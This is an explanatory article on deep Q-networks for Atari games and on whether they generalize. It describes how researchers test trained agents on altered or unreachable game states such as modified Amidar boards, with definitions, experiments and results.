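# Do deep Q-networks learn generalized representations? Testing Atari agents on slightly changed game states

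## How deep Q-networks play Atari, and what they are said to have learned

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that plays a video game by estimating how much reward will follow each available action. It takes recent frames of the game as input and outputs one estimate per action. The agent, which is the program playing the game, takes the action with the highest estimate. DeepMind, an AI company in London, first described the method in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, made the method famous when it appeared in *Nature* in February 2015. The games come from the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, and researchers run them in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a test platform that imitates the console in software.

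A DQN that scores well at one of these games may have learned how the game works, or it may have learned to roughly repeat the play it trained on. Researchers describe the first possibility as a generalized representation, meaning an internal encoding of the game that supports good decisions in states the agent did not train on. The two possibilities are hard to tell apart, partly because of how the method works.

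### Rewards and Q-values

At each step in reinforcement learning, the agent is in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, and receives a reward *r* and a new state *s′*. In Atari, the reward is the change in the score. A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards.

Most agents maximize a discounted return, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ slightly below 1. Mnih and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a point that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of an immediate point. Researchers deliberately train agents on this return but report the undiscounted score. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that agents generally score higher when they train on the discounted return, which discourages them from putting off scoring.

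The Q-value of an action is the discounted return to expect if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy from then on:

$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a\right]$$

An agent that had the Q-values of the best possible policy would need nothing else, since the highest number in any state would mark the best action. Q-learning approaches those values by trial. It relies on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: under the best policy, the value of an action equals the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with one entry per state and action, and after every step it moves one entry part of the way towards that sum:

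$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Suppose the agent is at a junction in a maze, and the table entry for going left is 2.0. The agent goes left, earns 1 point for completing a stretch of path, and reaches another junction, where the entries for the three possible actions are 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97, so the old entry was 1.97 too low. With a step size α of 0.1, the agent corrects a tenth of that gap, raising the entry to 2.197. A second pass, with nothing else changed, raises it to about 2.374. The 3.0 is itself an estimate, so any error in it also affects the target and the updated entry for the first junction.

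*Deep Q-Networks*, a set of course notes from Ontario Tech University, says the table is guaranteed to converge on the right values if the learning rate and the way the agent visits the states meet certain conditions. If the agent never visits a state, the table still holds its initial value for that state. An Atari game has far too many states for anyone to fill in a table.

### The network and its training

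Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network whose weights, θ, serve every state at once. The update keeps its form, except that it now adjusts the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde q(s',a') - q(s,a,\theta)\right]\nabla_\theta\, q(s,a,\theta)$$

The gradient at the end gives the direction to shift the weights so that the estimate for this state and action moves towards the target. (The tilde marks a second network, described below.) Since all states share the weights, each update also changes the estimates for other states, including ones the agent has never visited. Any ability a DQN has to generalize comes from this sharing, but nothing in the update rule ensures that the estimates for unvisited states move in the right direction.

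The console draws 60 frames a second, each 210 by 160 pixels. Because the Atari shows some objects only on alternate frames, Mnih and colleagues took the higher value of each pixel from two consecutive frames. They then shrank the picture to 84 by 84 pixels in greyscale. The network receives the last four such pictures as a stack, which shows where a ball is going as well as where it is. The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between, so it makes 15 decisions a second.

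The network begins with three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture and record how strongly each filter responds at each place. The first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8, the second has 64 of 4 by 4, and the third has 64 of 3 by 3. A fully connected layer of 512 units then combines the filters' responses, and an output layer turns the 512 activations into one Q-value for each of a game's 4 to 18 actions. Researchers who write about a DQN's representation of a state usually mean those 512 activations.

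Each filter uses the same weights across the whole screen, so it responds to a shape wherever the shape appears. The fully connected layer has separate weights for each filter at each position, and these make up about 1.6 million of the network's 1.7 million weights. A DQN could therefore respond to the player's figure anywhere on the screen but produce sensible action values only for positions that occurred in training.

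Training on frames in the order of play works badly because consecutive frames are nearly identical and the policy affects which data the agent collects. If moving left currently looks best, most new samples come from the left-hand side of the screen, and the network can get stuck in a feedback loop. Mnih and colleagues addressed this with a replay memory, which stores the agent's last million experiences (state, action, reward, next state). Each update uses 32 of these, drawn at random. They also used a second copy of the network, the target network, to estimate the value of the next state. This copy is updated only at intervals, which keeps the target more stable while the main network learns. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), two of the DeepMind team, report in *From Pixels to Actions* that performance deteriorated severely without replay. Even with replay, the network trains only on states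 that the agent's own play produced.

Under epsilon-greedy exploration, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it rates best. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames, then kept one action in ten random for the rest of training. They also clipped rewards during training, counting every gain as 1 and every loss as −1. This let them use the same learning rate for all games, but the agent could not tell a large reward from a small one. They trained a separate network for each game, with the same architecture and settings, for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play.

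Later studies rarely use the plain DQN of 2015. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018; journal version under the same title in *Applied AI Letters*, 2021), Witty, Lee and colleagues tested DQNs on altered versions of the game Amidar. Their DQNs included three additions that had become standard: double Q-learning, a dueling architecture and prioritized replay. *Deep In-GPU Experience Replay* (2018) describes double Q-learning as giving two networks alternating roles to reduce the ordinary DQN's tendency to overestimate action values. The dueling architecture splits the end of the network into two branches, one for the value of the state and one for the relative value of each action, and adds them to get the Q-values. Prioritized replay draws more often on the experiences the network can learn most from, and in *Prioritized Experience Replay*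 (2015) it beat uniform sampling on 41 of 49 games.

### The claim of 2015

Mnih and colleagues begin by saying that an agent in a complex world must "derive efficient representations of the environment from high-dimensional sensory inputs" and use them to "generalize past experience to new situations". Strictly read, this sentence states a problem. They then present the DQN as an answer to it, although none of their experiments puts a trained agent into an altered game. Others have since treated the sentence as a claim that the DQN does generalize in this way. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, quote it as such and complain that researchers rarely check it, because they train and evaluate their agents in identical environments. Mnih and colleagues explicitly claim only a narrower kind of generalization, that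 the learned representations are "able to generalize to data generated from policies other than its own".

Their best-known evidence is the DQN's scores. It beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 games. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a professional games tester with about two hours' practice at each game, it scored above 75% on 29 games. Montezuma's Revenge, which requires planning far ahead, came last, and Amidar came twelfth from the bottom, also below 75%.

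Mnih and colleagues examined the representation with t-SNE, a technique that draws high-dimensional data as a flat map with similar items close together. They let the agent play Space Invaders for two hours, recorded the 512 activations for each state, and mapped them. States that look alike landed near one another, but so did some that look different and had similar expected reward. Near the end of a level, for instance, the orange bunkers no longer matter much, and screens that visibly differed were still close together on the map. The researchers then added states from 30 minutes of human play. The human and agent points formed similar structures, with overlapping clusters, and the researchers concluded that the representation carries over to other players' states.

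The map is decent evidence about how the DQN encodes states, but rather weak evidence about how it behaves. Mnih and colleagues read the overlap as a sign that the DQN goes through sequences of states similar to those in human play, in which case many of the human states were hardly new to it. The map also records only activations. The agent did not take over from the human player in those states, so the map does not show whether it would have played well from them. Their plot of Q-values in Pong is similarly limited. The value of "down" falls from about 0.7 to −0.9 when pressing it would lose the ball, while the value of "up" stays high. These values are sensible, but they come from an ordinary rally.

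In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The trained DQN digs a tunnel at one side of the wall, and the ball then gets behind it and clears many bricks from the back. Mnih and colleagues describe this as a relatively long-term strategy, and it looks like one on video. But an agent that had merely settled into a series of returns that happens to open up the side would look the same. In *TOYBOX*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) point out that nobody could test whether the agent had learned a strategy in the ALE, where experimenters can't rearrange the bricks. They wrote their own version of the game to try to test it.

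### Why a high score leaves the question open

The original console had no source of randomness, and the ALE inherited this determinism. In almost every game, each episode starts from the same state, and the same sequence of actions always leads to the same result. An agent can therefore score well by finding one good sequence and repeating it regardless of what is on the screen. *Frog Soup* (2025) used a simple search on a deterministic version of Frogger, copying the game at every frame and trying each of the five actions. The search found a nine-point route in 23 minutes but ran out of memory while looking for a tenth point.

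Machado and colleagues tested an extreme version of this idea with an algorithm they named the Brute. It stores the histories of actions and frames it has experienced as a tree, calculates the value of each branch backwards from the end, and follows the best path found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. It makes no use of similarities between situations. After 50 million frames, it nevertheless scored about twice as much as a DQN at Asterix and Space Invaders, though it did far worse at the other three games in the comparison.

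Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions to separate memorized routes from policies that respond to the game. At every time step, the game has some chance (here 25%) of repeating the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one, so the agent can't rely on replaying an exact sequence of moves. They trained both algorithms with and without sticky actions and compared average scores over the last 100 episodes of training.

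| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores collapsed and the DQN's barely changed, so a DQN can learn something better than a fixed sequence of button presses, at least in these five games. In *Dopamine* (2018), sticky actions typically lowered the scores of DQN and of Rainbow, an agent that combines several later improvements, but both still learned. Mnih and colleagues had taken other precautions in 2015. They evaluated each agent over 30 games that began with a random number of idle steps, and they made 5% of its actions random. Idle starts are a weak precaution because the game remains deterministic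 afterwards and, according to Machado and colleagues, methods like the Brute still do well.

However, each DQN in the table was trained and scored under the same rule, so the figures do not show how an agent trained without sticky actions would perform if they were suddenly introduced. Sticky actions also only delay occasional moves, without rearranging the objects on the screen. A policy can respond to the screen and absorb such small disturbances, yet still work only on screens close to those on its usual route.

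Higher scores in the training game do not show that an agent has learned general representations either. The MEME agent of *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) trained on Amidar and, with sticky actions, averaged about 7,280 points in that game after 200 million frames and about 20,777 after a billion. Researchers test image classifiers on pictures kept out of training, but Atari research mostly had no equivalent test. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* links testing agents in their training environment to policies that do badly when the environment changes even slightly.

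### Amidar and the filled segment

Amidar is a good game for finding this kind of failure because so little in it varies. It resembles Pac-Man with simpler rules. The player moves along a grid of 88 horizontal and vertical line segments, earns points the first time they cover each one, and aims to fill them all. Five enemies also move along the grid, and touching any of them ends the episode. The player and the enemies always start in the same positions. From watching the game, Tosch and colleagues concluded that the enemies follow fixed loops, probably read from a stored list of positions, whatever the player does. An agent that repeats the same moves from the start will therefore meet the same enemies in the same places.

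In such a game, a policy can do well by following one good route on a fixed schedule. Another policy might head for unfilled segments and avoid enemies wherever they are. The two could earn the same score on the unaltered game.

Witty and colleagues wrote Intervenidar, a close imitation of Amidar in which the experimenter can alter the board, and trained a DQN on it with the three additions described above. Their paper opens with two runs of the trained agent, one from the normal start and one from the same state except that one line segment is already filled in. The agent collected an order of magnitude less reward in the second run, even though it had one segment fewer to cover and so started at least as close to finishing the level. No sequence of moves leads to the altered state, because a segment fills only when the player covers it and the player has not yet moved. The researchers did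 not search for a change that would fool the network, as they would in an adversarial attack on its pixels.

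## Stating the claim so that a test can refute it

An experiment can refute the claim that a DQN learns a generalized representation only if researchers first specify which states the agent should handle and how well it should perform in them. Holding out some of the data for testing, as researchers do with image classifiers, is not enough, because the agent's policy determines which states appear in the data.

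### Why held-out data is not enough

Witty and colleagues consider the closest equivalent to the classifier's test, which is to leave some of the agent's recorded experiences out of the updates and check the network on them afterwards. But these come from the same play as the rest, so if a DQN has settled on one route through Amidar, both sets consist mostly of that route. The network could then make excellent value estimates on the held-out experiences yet fail one junction off the route. The check measures how well an agent uses the data it has collected, but leaves out exploration, which determines what data it collects.

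A policy can also make a bad cue look reliable. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits* (2023). A policy influences what the agent observes later, so it can create correlations that hold only while the agent keeps to its usual path. Suppose an Amidar agent always arrives at a certain junction having just filled the segment on its left. Turning right whenever that segment is filled then works every time, although the filled segment isn't why turning right is a good move. Held-out experiences from the same policy contain the same coincidence, so testing on them can't reveal that the agent relies on it.

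Where a game has many levels, researchers can hold out whole levels instead. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) was inspired by a benchmark that trains agents on some levels of Sonic the Hedgehog and tests them on others. In Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels, agents usually train on 200 levels and then play the full range. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the generalization gap as the average return on the training levels minus the average return on the test levels. It notes that an agent playing at random has a gap of about zero, so a small gap can mislead. An Amidar agent trains on one fixed game, so researchers have to divide up that game's states.

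### Three classes of state

Witty and colleagues classify game states by how an agent could reach them. Let *S* be the set of all valid states, π the trained agent's policy, and α a probability close to zero. Every episode begins in one of the game's start states.

$$S_{\text{on}} = \{s \in S : \Pr(\text{agent meets } s \mid \pi) > \alpha\}$$

$$S_{\text{reachable}} = \{s \in S : \Pr(\text{agent meets } s \mid \pi') > \alpha \text{ for some policy } \pi'\}$$

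$$S_{\text{off}} = S_{\text{reachable}} \setminus S_{\text{on}} \qquad S_{\text{unreachable}} = S \setminus S_{\text{reachable}}$$

A state is valid if the game's rules specify what happens next. This excludes screens of random pixels, where nobody would expect an Amidar agent to act sensibly. On-policy states are those the agent meets in its own play. Off-policy states are those that some other policy would reach from the same start. Unreachable states are valid states that no policy reaches.

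In Amidar, the state the agent reaches after its first hundred steps is on-policy. If a person plays those steps in another direction and then hands over the controls, the agent will probably be in an off-policy state. A state with one segment filled before the player has moved is unreachable.

Unreachable states are useful for testing because they are certain to be new to the agent. The agent may have visited off-policy states during training, while exploring or following an earlier version of its policy, and someone who has only the finished agent cannot check. But if they know the game it trained in, they can be sure it never trained on an unreachable state.

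### Repetition, interpolation and extrapolation

For each class of state, Witty and colleagues define a kind of competence. Write v̂(*s*) for the agent's estimate of a state's value, v_π(*s*) for the value its policy actually obtains from there, and v\*(*s*) for the value the best possible policy would obtain. An agent has high repetition performance if, for every on-policy state,

$$|\hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)| < \delta \quad\text{and}\quad v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) < \beta$$

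where δ and β are small positive thresholds. The estimate has to be accurate, and the play has to be close to optimal. High interpolation performance requires the same of the Q-values, for every action in every off-policy state:

$$|\hat q(s,a) - q_\pi(s,a)| < \delta \quad\text{and}\quad q^*(s,a) - q_\pi(s,a) < \beta$$

High extrapolation performance means that the same two conditions hold for every action in every unreachable state. The terms come from prediction problems, where interpolation is estimating between known data points and extrapolation is estimating beyond them.

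Suppose δ and β are both 1, and the best play from some state would earn 10. A DQN that estimates 9 and then collects 4 fails the δ condition because its estimate is off by 5, and the β condition because its play falls 6 short. If it had estimated 4 and collected 4, it would have failed only the β condition. If it had estimated 6 and collected 10, it would have played perfectly but failed the δ condition. The definitions therefore require accurate estimates as well as good decisions. Good decisions don't depend on accurate estimates, because a DQN chooses actions by ranking its estimates, and adding the same amount to all of them would leave its choice unchanged. *Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter workshop version of the study by Witty, Lee and colleagues, states that the definitions assume an agent that outputs value estimates. For an agent that outputs only action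 probabilities, researchers can apply the β condition but not the δ condition.

An ordinary Atari score roughly measures repetition, which Witty and colleagues call the weakest of the three. *Building an Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Lee, 2020), a thesis proposal by a member of the team, restates the other two but leaves repetition out of its numbered definitions.

A small gridworld shows why Witty and colleagues want extrapolation as well as interpolation. The agent always starts from the same square and can move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. It earns 1 point for reaching a goal square. Because it can never move left, it can't reach the upper left corner, the lower left corner, or an area just past a wall at the lower left.

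This agent learns Q-values in a lookup table. Given enough exploration, the entries for every reachable state converge to the correct values. The agent then satisfies repetition and interpolation for any δ and β, however small. Yet few people would say it generalizes, because it cannot estimate the value of a state it has not visited.

If the agent is instead placed in the upper left corner, it could still reach the goal, but the table's entries for the corner hold their initial values. If those are all zero, the agent has no reason to prefer one move to another. It may miss the goal, which makes its play suboptimal. It may also reach the goal by chance, because any route there eventually enters squares where the table is correct, but then its estimate of zero for the corner was too low. Either way it fails the extrapolation definition, the only one of the three that matches the ordinary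 judgment that this agent doesn't generalize.

### What the definitions leave open

Taken literally, extrapolation requires good play in every unreachable state, including boards where enemies have surrounded the player and escape takes perfect timing. No agent or human player is likely to meet that standard. Each of Amidar's 88 segments is either filled or unfilled, which gives 2⁸⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10²⁶, not counting the positions of the player and enemies. No experiment could confirm good play in all of them, and one bad state is enough to refute the claim. A single failure in a contrived position would therefore mean very little. The size of the failures and how ordinary the boards look matter much more. In practice, Witty and colleagues treat generalization as a matter of degree. In their conclusion, they describe it as whatever performance measure the researcher chooses, taken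 over the three classes of state, and they themselves measure the reward the agent collects and the error in its value estimates.

The breadth of the definition is useful because an agent could pass one kind of test with no representation of the game at all. Amidar's enemies follow fixed loops, so an agent that blindly repeated its usual moves on the board with one filled segment would lose little more than the points for that segment. Starting the player somewhere else would probably make it fail, which is why researchers need several kinds of unreachable state. Blind repetition also can't explain the DQN's collapse on the board with the filled segment, so the network must have been responding badly to the screen.

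Witty and colleagues say that the DQN decides badly in states that "differ only slightly" from on-policy ones, but their definitions include no measure of distance. One could count the changed pixels, count the changed latent variables, or ask people, and these methods would often give different results. A new colour scheme alters every pixel but no latent variable, while moving the player alters one latent variable and a few pixels but may require an entirely different route. Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, describes boards that differ only in where the goal is. These boards are nearly identical as inputs, but the right moves on them can be opposite. Witty and colleagues used their judgment to choose changes that seemed small beside the original game, and they advise others to base their changes on the variation they expect where the agent will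 be used. That seems sensible, but a critic could still reply that some change was not small.

Whether a state is reachable also depends on the start states. If Amidar filled one random segment before every game, the same board would be reachable, though it would look no different. A state can therefore look quite ordinary and still be unreachable under a particular training set-up.

The threshold α hardly matters in a deterministic game with a single start, because a fixed policy either reaches a state or doesn't, but it can matter a great deal in a random game. Under sticky actions with a 25% chance of a repeat, the chance that a hundred decisions in a row all take effect as chosen is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion. If each repeat would put the player somewhere slightly different, almost any exact state late in the game is about that rare. Most of the agent's normal late play would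 then count as unreachable with α at one in a million.

### Four kinds of change

At least four kinds of robustness test are worth distinguishing. People often describe changes to the screen, the situation and the game as if they were all the same test.

| Kind of change | What it alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial noise | Pixels, selected to mislead the network | A faint pattern computed from the network's weights |
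| Natural image change | Pixels, with no attempt to mislead | New colours or a new camera angle |
| Change to latent state | The situation in the game | A segment that is already filled |
| Change to the rules | What follows from a state and an action | Enemies that choose their path differently |

The right action stays the same under either kind of pixel change, so the agent only has to recognize a familiar situation. A change to the latent state can make a different action right, so the agent has to work out what to do in the new situation.

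Witty and colleagues reasonably treat rule changes as transfer learning. An agent that starts on an altered board may later reach states it knows, where what it learned is still true. But changing the rules changes the optimal values, so the right action in a familiar state may be different. They therefore tested a new way for enemies to move in a separate experiment and retrained part of the network. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, tested DQNs across the alternative modes of Atari games, which is closer to transfer in this sense. *Breaking Habits* (2025) similarly distinguishes unfamiliar trajectories in the same environment from environments with altered rewards, observations or dynamics.

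The line between a change of state and a change of rules is not sharp. Witty and colleagues count an extra line segment as a change of state, though it lets the player move where no move was possible before. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, show that if the agent's observation contains everything that affects rewards and transitions, one can rewrite any variation between environments as a different starting state under a single set of rules. By that criterion the extra segment belongs to the state, because it is visible on the screen. An enemy with a new movement rule can look just like the old one, in which case the agent cannot tell from the opening frames which rule applies.

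### Whether the test is fair

An obvious objection is that training on one fixed game cannot determine what an agent does in states the game never produces. Charniak trained agents on a 7 by 7 grid surrounded by walls, using between 1 and 16 boards, and tested them on boards with the goal in a new place. With a single training board, "go to the goal" and "go to this square" earn the same reward, so nothing in training favours one over the other. At test time, the Q-learning agent headed for the old square. More generally, according to the survey, improving generalization without further assumptions is an underspecified problem, and one can design tasks in which success in a new setting is impossible without strong knowledge of that setting.

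Charniak then built some assumptions into the agents. He switched to REINFORCE, which adjusts action probabilities directly, and redrew the grid so that the agent was always at its centre. He then made the network treat rotated and mirrored views alike. The agents completed a larger share of the test boards after each step.

| Set-up | 1 training board | 16 training boards |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 7% | 5% |
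| REINFORCE | 18% | 28% |
| REINFORCE, agent-centred view | 35% | 90% |
| REINFORCE, agent-centred view, built-in symmetry | 89% | 100% |

These agents used a far simpler network than a DQN, and Charniak thinks a much larger one with a lot more training could probably learn what the goal's position means. But the table supports half of the objection, because experience alone did not fully determine the agents' behaviour, and the designer's assumptions determined much of the rest. The table also shows that agents can play well in unreachable states, even after training on one board.

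The reply to the objection is that the test checks a claim. Anyone who says that a DQN has a generalized representation of Amidar implies that it will decide well on a valid Amidar board. If training leaves its behaviour on such a board undetermined, then a high training score was never evidence for the claim, and the objection supports the sceptics. Witty and colleagues add that other systems have managed it, citing Schema Networks, which used a more suitable representation and extrapolated well under similar conditions. Lee also wants such tests because explaining why an agent acted as it did requires some idea of what it would have done in a different situation.

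Someone who had learned to play Amidar would also have little trouble with a segment that was already filled. People bring years of experience from outside the game, so this is a poor way to compare human and machine learning, but it is a fair guide to what people mean when they say a player understands a game.

The objection is also stronger against some changes than others. Charniak's agent, trained on one board, had never seen the goal anywhere else. An Amidar agent sees filled segments in every game, along with the player and enemies in their starting positions, so the altered board only combines familiar parts in a new way. The survey calls success at this kind of recombination systematicity, a term it takes from research on language. The agent must generalize further to handle an extra line segment, because it has never seen a path in that place.

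### The definitions in 2026

Weltevrede and colleagues apply reachability to contextual decision processes, in which each episode has a context, such as a floor plan, that stays fixed until the episode ends. They call a state reachable if some policy has a nonzero chance of encountering it in training, so they need no α. In their Four Rooms gridworld, the agent can't move the doorways or the goal, so a floor plan with new doorways is unreachable. One that differs from a training plan only in the agent's starting square is reachable. In Amidar, by contrast, moving the player before the game begins does produce an unreachable state, because the enemies are still where they started. Weltevrede and colleagues also make the lookup-table argument: a policy that completely overfits to the reachable states would appear to generalize perfectly to tests that begin in them. They therefore evaluate their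 training method, Explore-Go, on unreachable contexts.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, study agents that do not always observe their rewards. Their example is a robot that waters plants on a 10 by 10 grid. The robot learns a model that predicts rewards, and a DQN trains on the predictions. The researchers define overgeneralization as the model's squared error where rewards are hidden, divided by its squared error where they are visible. They call overgeneralization "very similar" to extrapolation on unreachable states.

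When the robot could see rewards only in the left half of the room, the ratio was 1.004, and it watered the plants properly on both sides. Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put cacti in the right half, where rewards were hidden and watering a cactus gave a reward of −1. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants, and the ratio rose above 2 billion. Predicting +1 where the truth is −1 gives a squared error of only 4, so the ratio must have been that large mostly because its denominator, the error on visible rewards, was close to zero.

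The resemblance to unreachable states is also loose. The robot visits the cacti during training and lacks only the reward for watering them, so those states are reachable in Witty and colleagues' terms. The fairness objection fully applies here, because nothing the robot observed indicated that cacti should stay dry. Mohammedalamen and Bowling propose caution as a remedy, and they tested it in a further experiment where the robot could learn about cacti but then met unfamiliar plants. They trained 500 reward models and chose policies that did well under the most pessimistic of ten sampled at a time. The cautious robot watered some unfamiliar plants about a fifth as often as before, and it watered the familiar ones slightly more.

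## Producing the test states

Off-policy states are the easiest test states to produce because they require no change to the game. A person or another program plays for a while, and then the trained agent takes over. Unreachable states take more work because researchers have to edit the game.

### Idle starts, human starts and sticky actions

Researchers varied how Atari games begin well before Witty and colleagues sorted states into classes, mainly to stop agents from scoring well by replaying a memorized route. The simplest method is the idle steps that Mnih and colleagues used in 2015, usually called no-ops. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) gives their number as 0 to 30. The enemies move while the player waits, so the agent takes over in a slightly different position each time. The size of the difference depends on the game. In Freeway, where the player steers a chicken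 across a busy road, Machado and colleagues report that no-ops have no effect. No-ops still remained common for years, so *First return, then explore* (2020) evaluates its agent with both no-ops and sticky actions.

Human starts change the situation much more. Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) introduced them in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well an agent copes with states it may not have trained on. The researchers took 100 random states from a professional player's games, ran the agent from each one, and counted only the points the agent earned. In Amidar, a DQN that averaged 739.5 points after no-op starts averaged 133.4 after human starts, even though games could last up to 30 minutes in the human-start test and only 5 in the no-op test. The professional's listed scores for the two tests were 1,676 after no-op starts and 1,540 after human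 starts, so the later starts don't seem to have left many fewer points to earn. In at least six of the 49 games, the DQN did worse after human starts than an agent that pressed buttons at random.

A score from a late start is still hard to interpret. Machado and colleagues give the example of Pong, where a player can win 21 points in a full game but not from a position where some of those points have already been scored. They also note that it is hard for researchers to choose meaningful starting points without introducing bias.

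Their sticky actions disturb the whole game instead of its beginning. If the agent chooses action *a* at step *t*, the game executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

where $A_{t-1}$ is the action it executed one step earlier and ς is usually 0.25. The game makes this draw on every frame, while the agent normally decides only on every fourth. A new action therefore starts late a quarter of the time, but it fails to start at all before the next decision only once in 256 times (0.25⁴). The average delay is about a third of a frame, or six thousandths of a second.

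Machado and colleagues preferred sticky actions to replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones, because in Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one wrong hop can be fatal. With sticky actions, the agent can stop pressing a direction shortly before the edge, and the old action will probably not last long enough to carry the player over.

Since such short delays keep the agent close to its usual route, researchers need other methods to put it in really unfamiliar positions.

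### Taking over partway through a game

Witty and colleagues used three methods to produce off-policy states in Amidar. In each, the game is played for *n* steps before the tested agent takes control, with *n* set to 100, 200 and so on up to 900. If a step is one decision, and there are 15 decisions a second, the agent takes over between 7 seconds and a minute into the game.

| Method | Who plays before the handover | Settings |
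|---|---|---|
| *k* random actions | The tested agent for *n* steps, then *k* random actions | *k* = 10 or 20 |
| Human starts | A person for *n* steps | 4 people, 30 games each; 75 sampled action sequences |
| Agent swaps | Another trained agent for *n* steps | 5 alternative agents |

The first method, called *k* off-policy actions or *k*-OPA, is the easiest to scale up because it needs no second player. It is probably also the mildest. On a horizontal stretch of the grid, only two of the five movement actions would shift the player, and they point in opposite directions. If the other three do nothing there, 10 random actions typically leave the player about two moves from where it started, and 20 leave it about three moves away. The enemies keep moving for all 10 or 20 steps, so the main effect is that the player falls slightly behind its usual schedule. Larger values of *k* would move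 the player further, but would also make an enemy more likely to end the episode before the agent regains control.

For the human starts, the researchers randomly selected 75 action sequences longer than 1,000 steps from the 120 games and took a state at each of the nine handover points, giving 675 states. Human play is useful because it differs from an agent's in ways that are hard to design. People may ignore the score and explore, or do something because it is fun. The 1,000-step minimum favours games in which the person survived for a while, so the sample contains few positions that led to an early death.

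Agent swaps put the tested agent into the middle of another agent's game. As far as Witty and colleagues knew, nobody had used this method to measure generalization before. The five alternative agents were the baseline DQN, one that began each training episode with 50 random actions, one with half as many channels in its convolutional layers, one with only two convolutional layers, and one with 256 units in its fully connected layer instead of 512. When the tested agent was one of the five, they used states from the other four.

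Whether those states are off-policy depends on how differently the agents play. All five trained on the same game for the same rewards, and Witty and colleagues say only that they believed the policies would differ enough. They advise others to think critically about whether such states differ from the tested agent's own, which can be hard to measure. The number of distinct states may also be small. If each alternative agent plays the same game every time, five agents and nine handover points give at most 45.

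### What off-policy states can miss

An agent that plays well after a handover may have visited the same state in training and be repeating what it learned there, like the lookup table in the gridworld. This is more likely for states soon after the start than for states at step 900, because the agent's poor policies early in training usually don't survive that long.

Poor play after a handover is also difficult to explain, because so much has changed at once. With a human start at step 500, the player is in an unusual place, a different set of segments is filled, and the remaining points are in different parts of the board. Any one of these changes could have caused the failure, or two of them together. Witty and colleagues describe this as confounding, because the parts of the latent state vary together and the experimenter can't tell which of them matters.

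Amidar's enemies follow fixed loops, so after 500 steps they are in the same five places whether a person, another agent or the tested agent has been playing. Human starts and agent swaps can therefore change the player's position and the board, but not where the enemies are at a given step. No-ops change the enemies' timing relative to the player, but they shift all five by the same amount. To test how the agent responds when a single enemy is somewhere new, researchers have to move that enemy themselves.

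### Five changes to Amidar

Witty and colleagues distinguish two kinds of intervention on the latent state. An existential intervention adds or removes an entity, such as an enemy. A parameterized intervention keeps the same entities but changes a value of one of them, such as its position. The researchers made five changes to Amidar, all before play began.

| Intervention | Kind | Altered starting state |
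|---|---|---|
| Add a line segment | Existential | One new vertical segment at a random place on the board |
| Fill line segments | Parameterized | One to four randomly chosen, non-adjacent segments already filled |
| Remove enemies | Existential | One to four randomly chosen enemies missing |
| Shift an enemy | Parameterized | One randomly chosen enemy moved 1 to 20 steps along its path |
| Move the player | Parameterized | Player on a random unoccupied tile, with at least one tile between it and any enemy |

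The interventions differ in how many states they can produce. There are only 30 ways to remove between one and four of the five enemies, and 100 ways to shift one enemy by 1 to 20 steps, so an experimenter could try them all. Filling up to four of the 88 segments gives about 2.4 million boards, slightly fewer once adjacent segments are excluded, so a result for filled segments is an average over a small sample of those boards.

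The five changes also differ in how they affect the game's difficulty. Removing enemies makes it safer. Filling segments leaves fewer points on the board, though four segments are less than 5% of the total. Adding a segment offers extra points and may also give the player a safe place, because enemies that follow fixed paths would be unlikely to enter it. Shifting an enemy could block the agent's usual route. Moving the player is the most drastic change, since the agent may need a new route from the first step, and one tile of clearance is not much if an enemy is heading towards the player.

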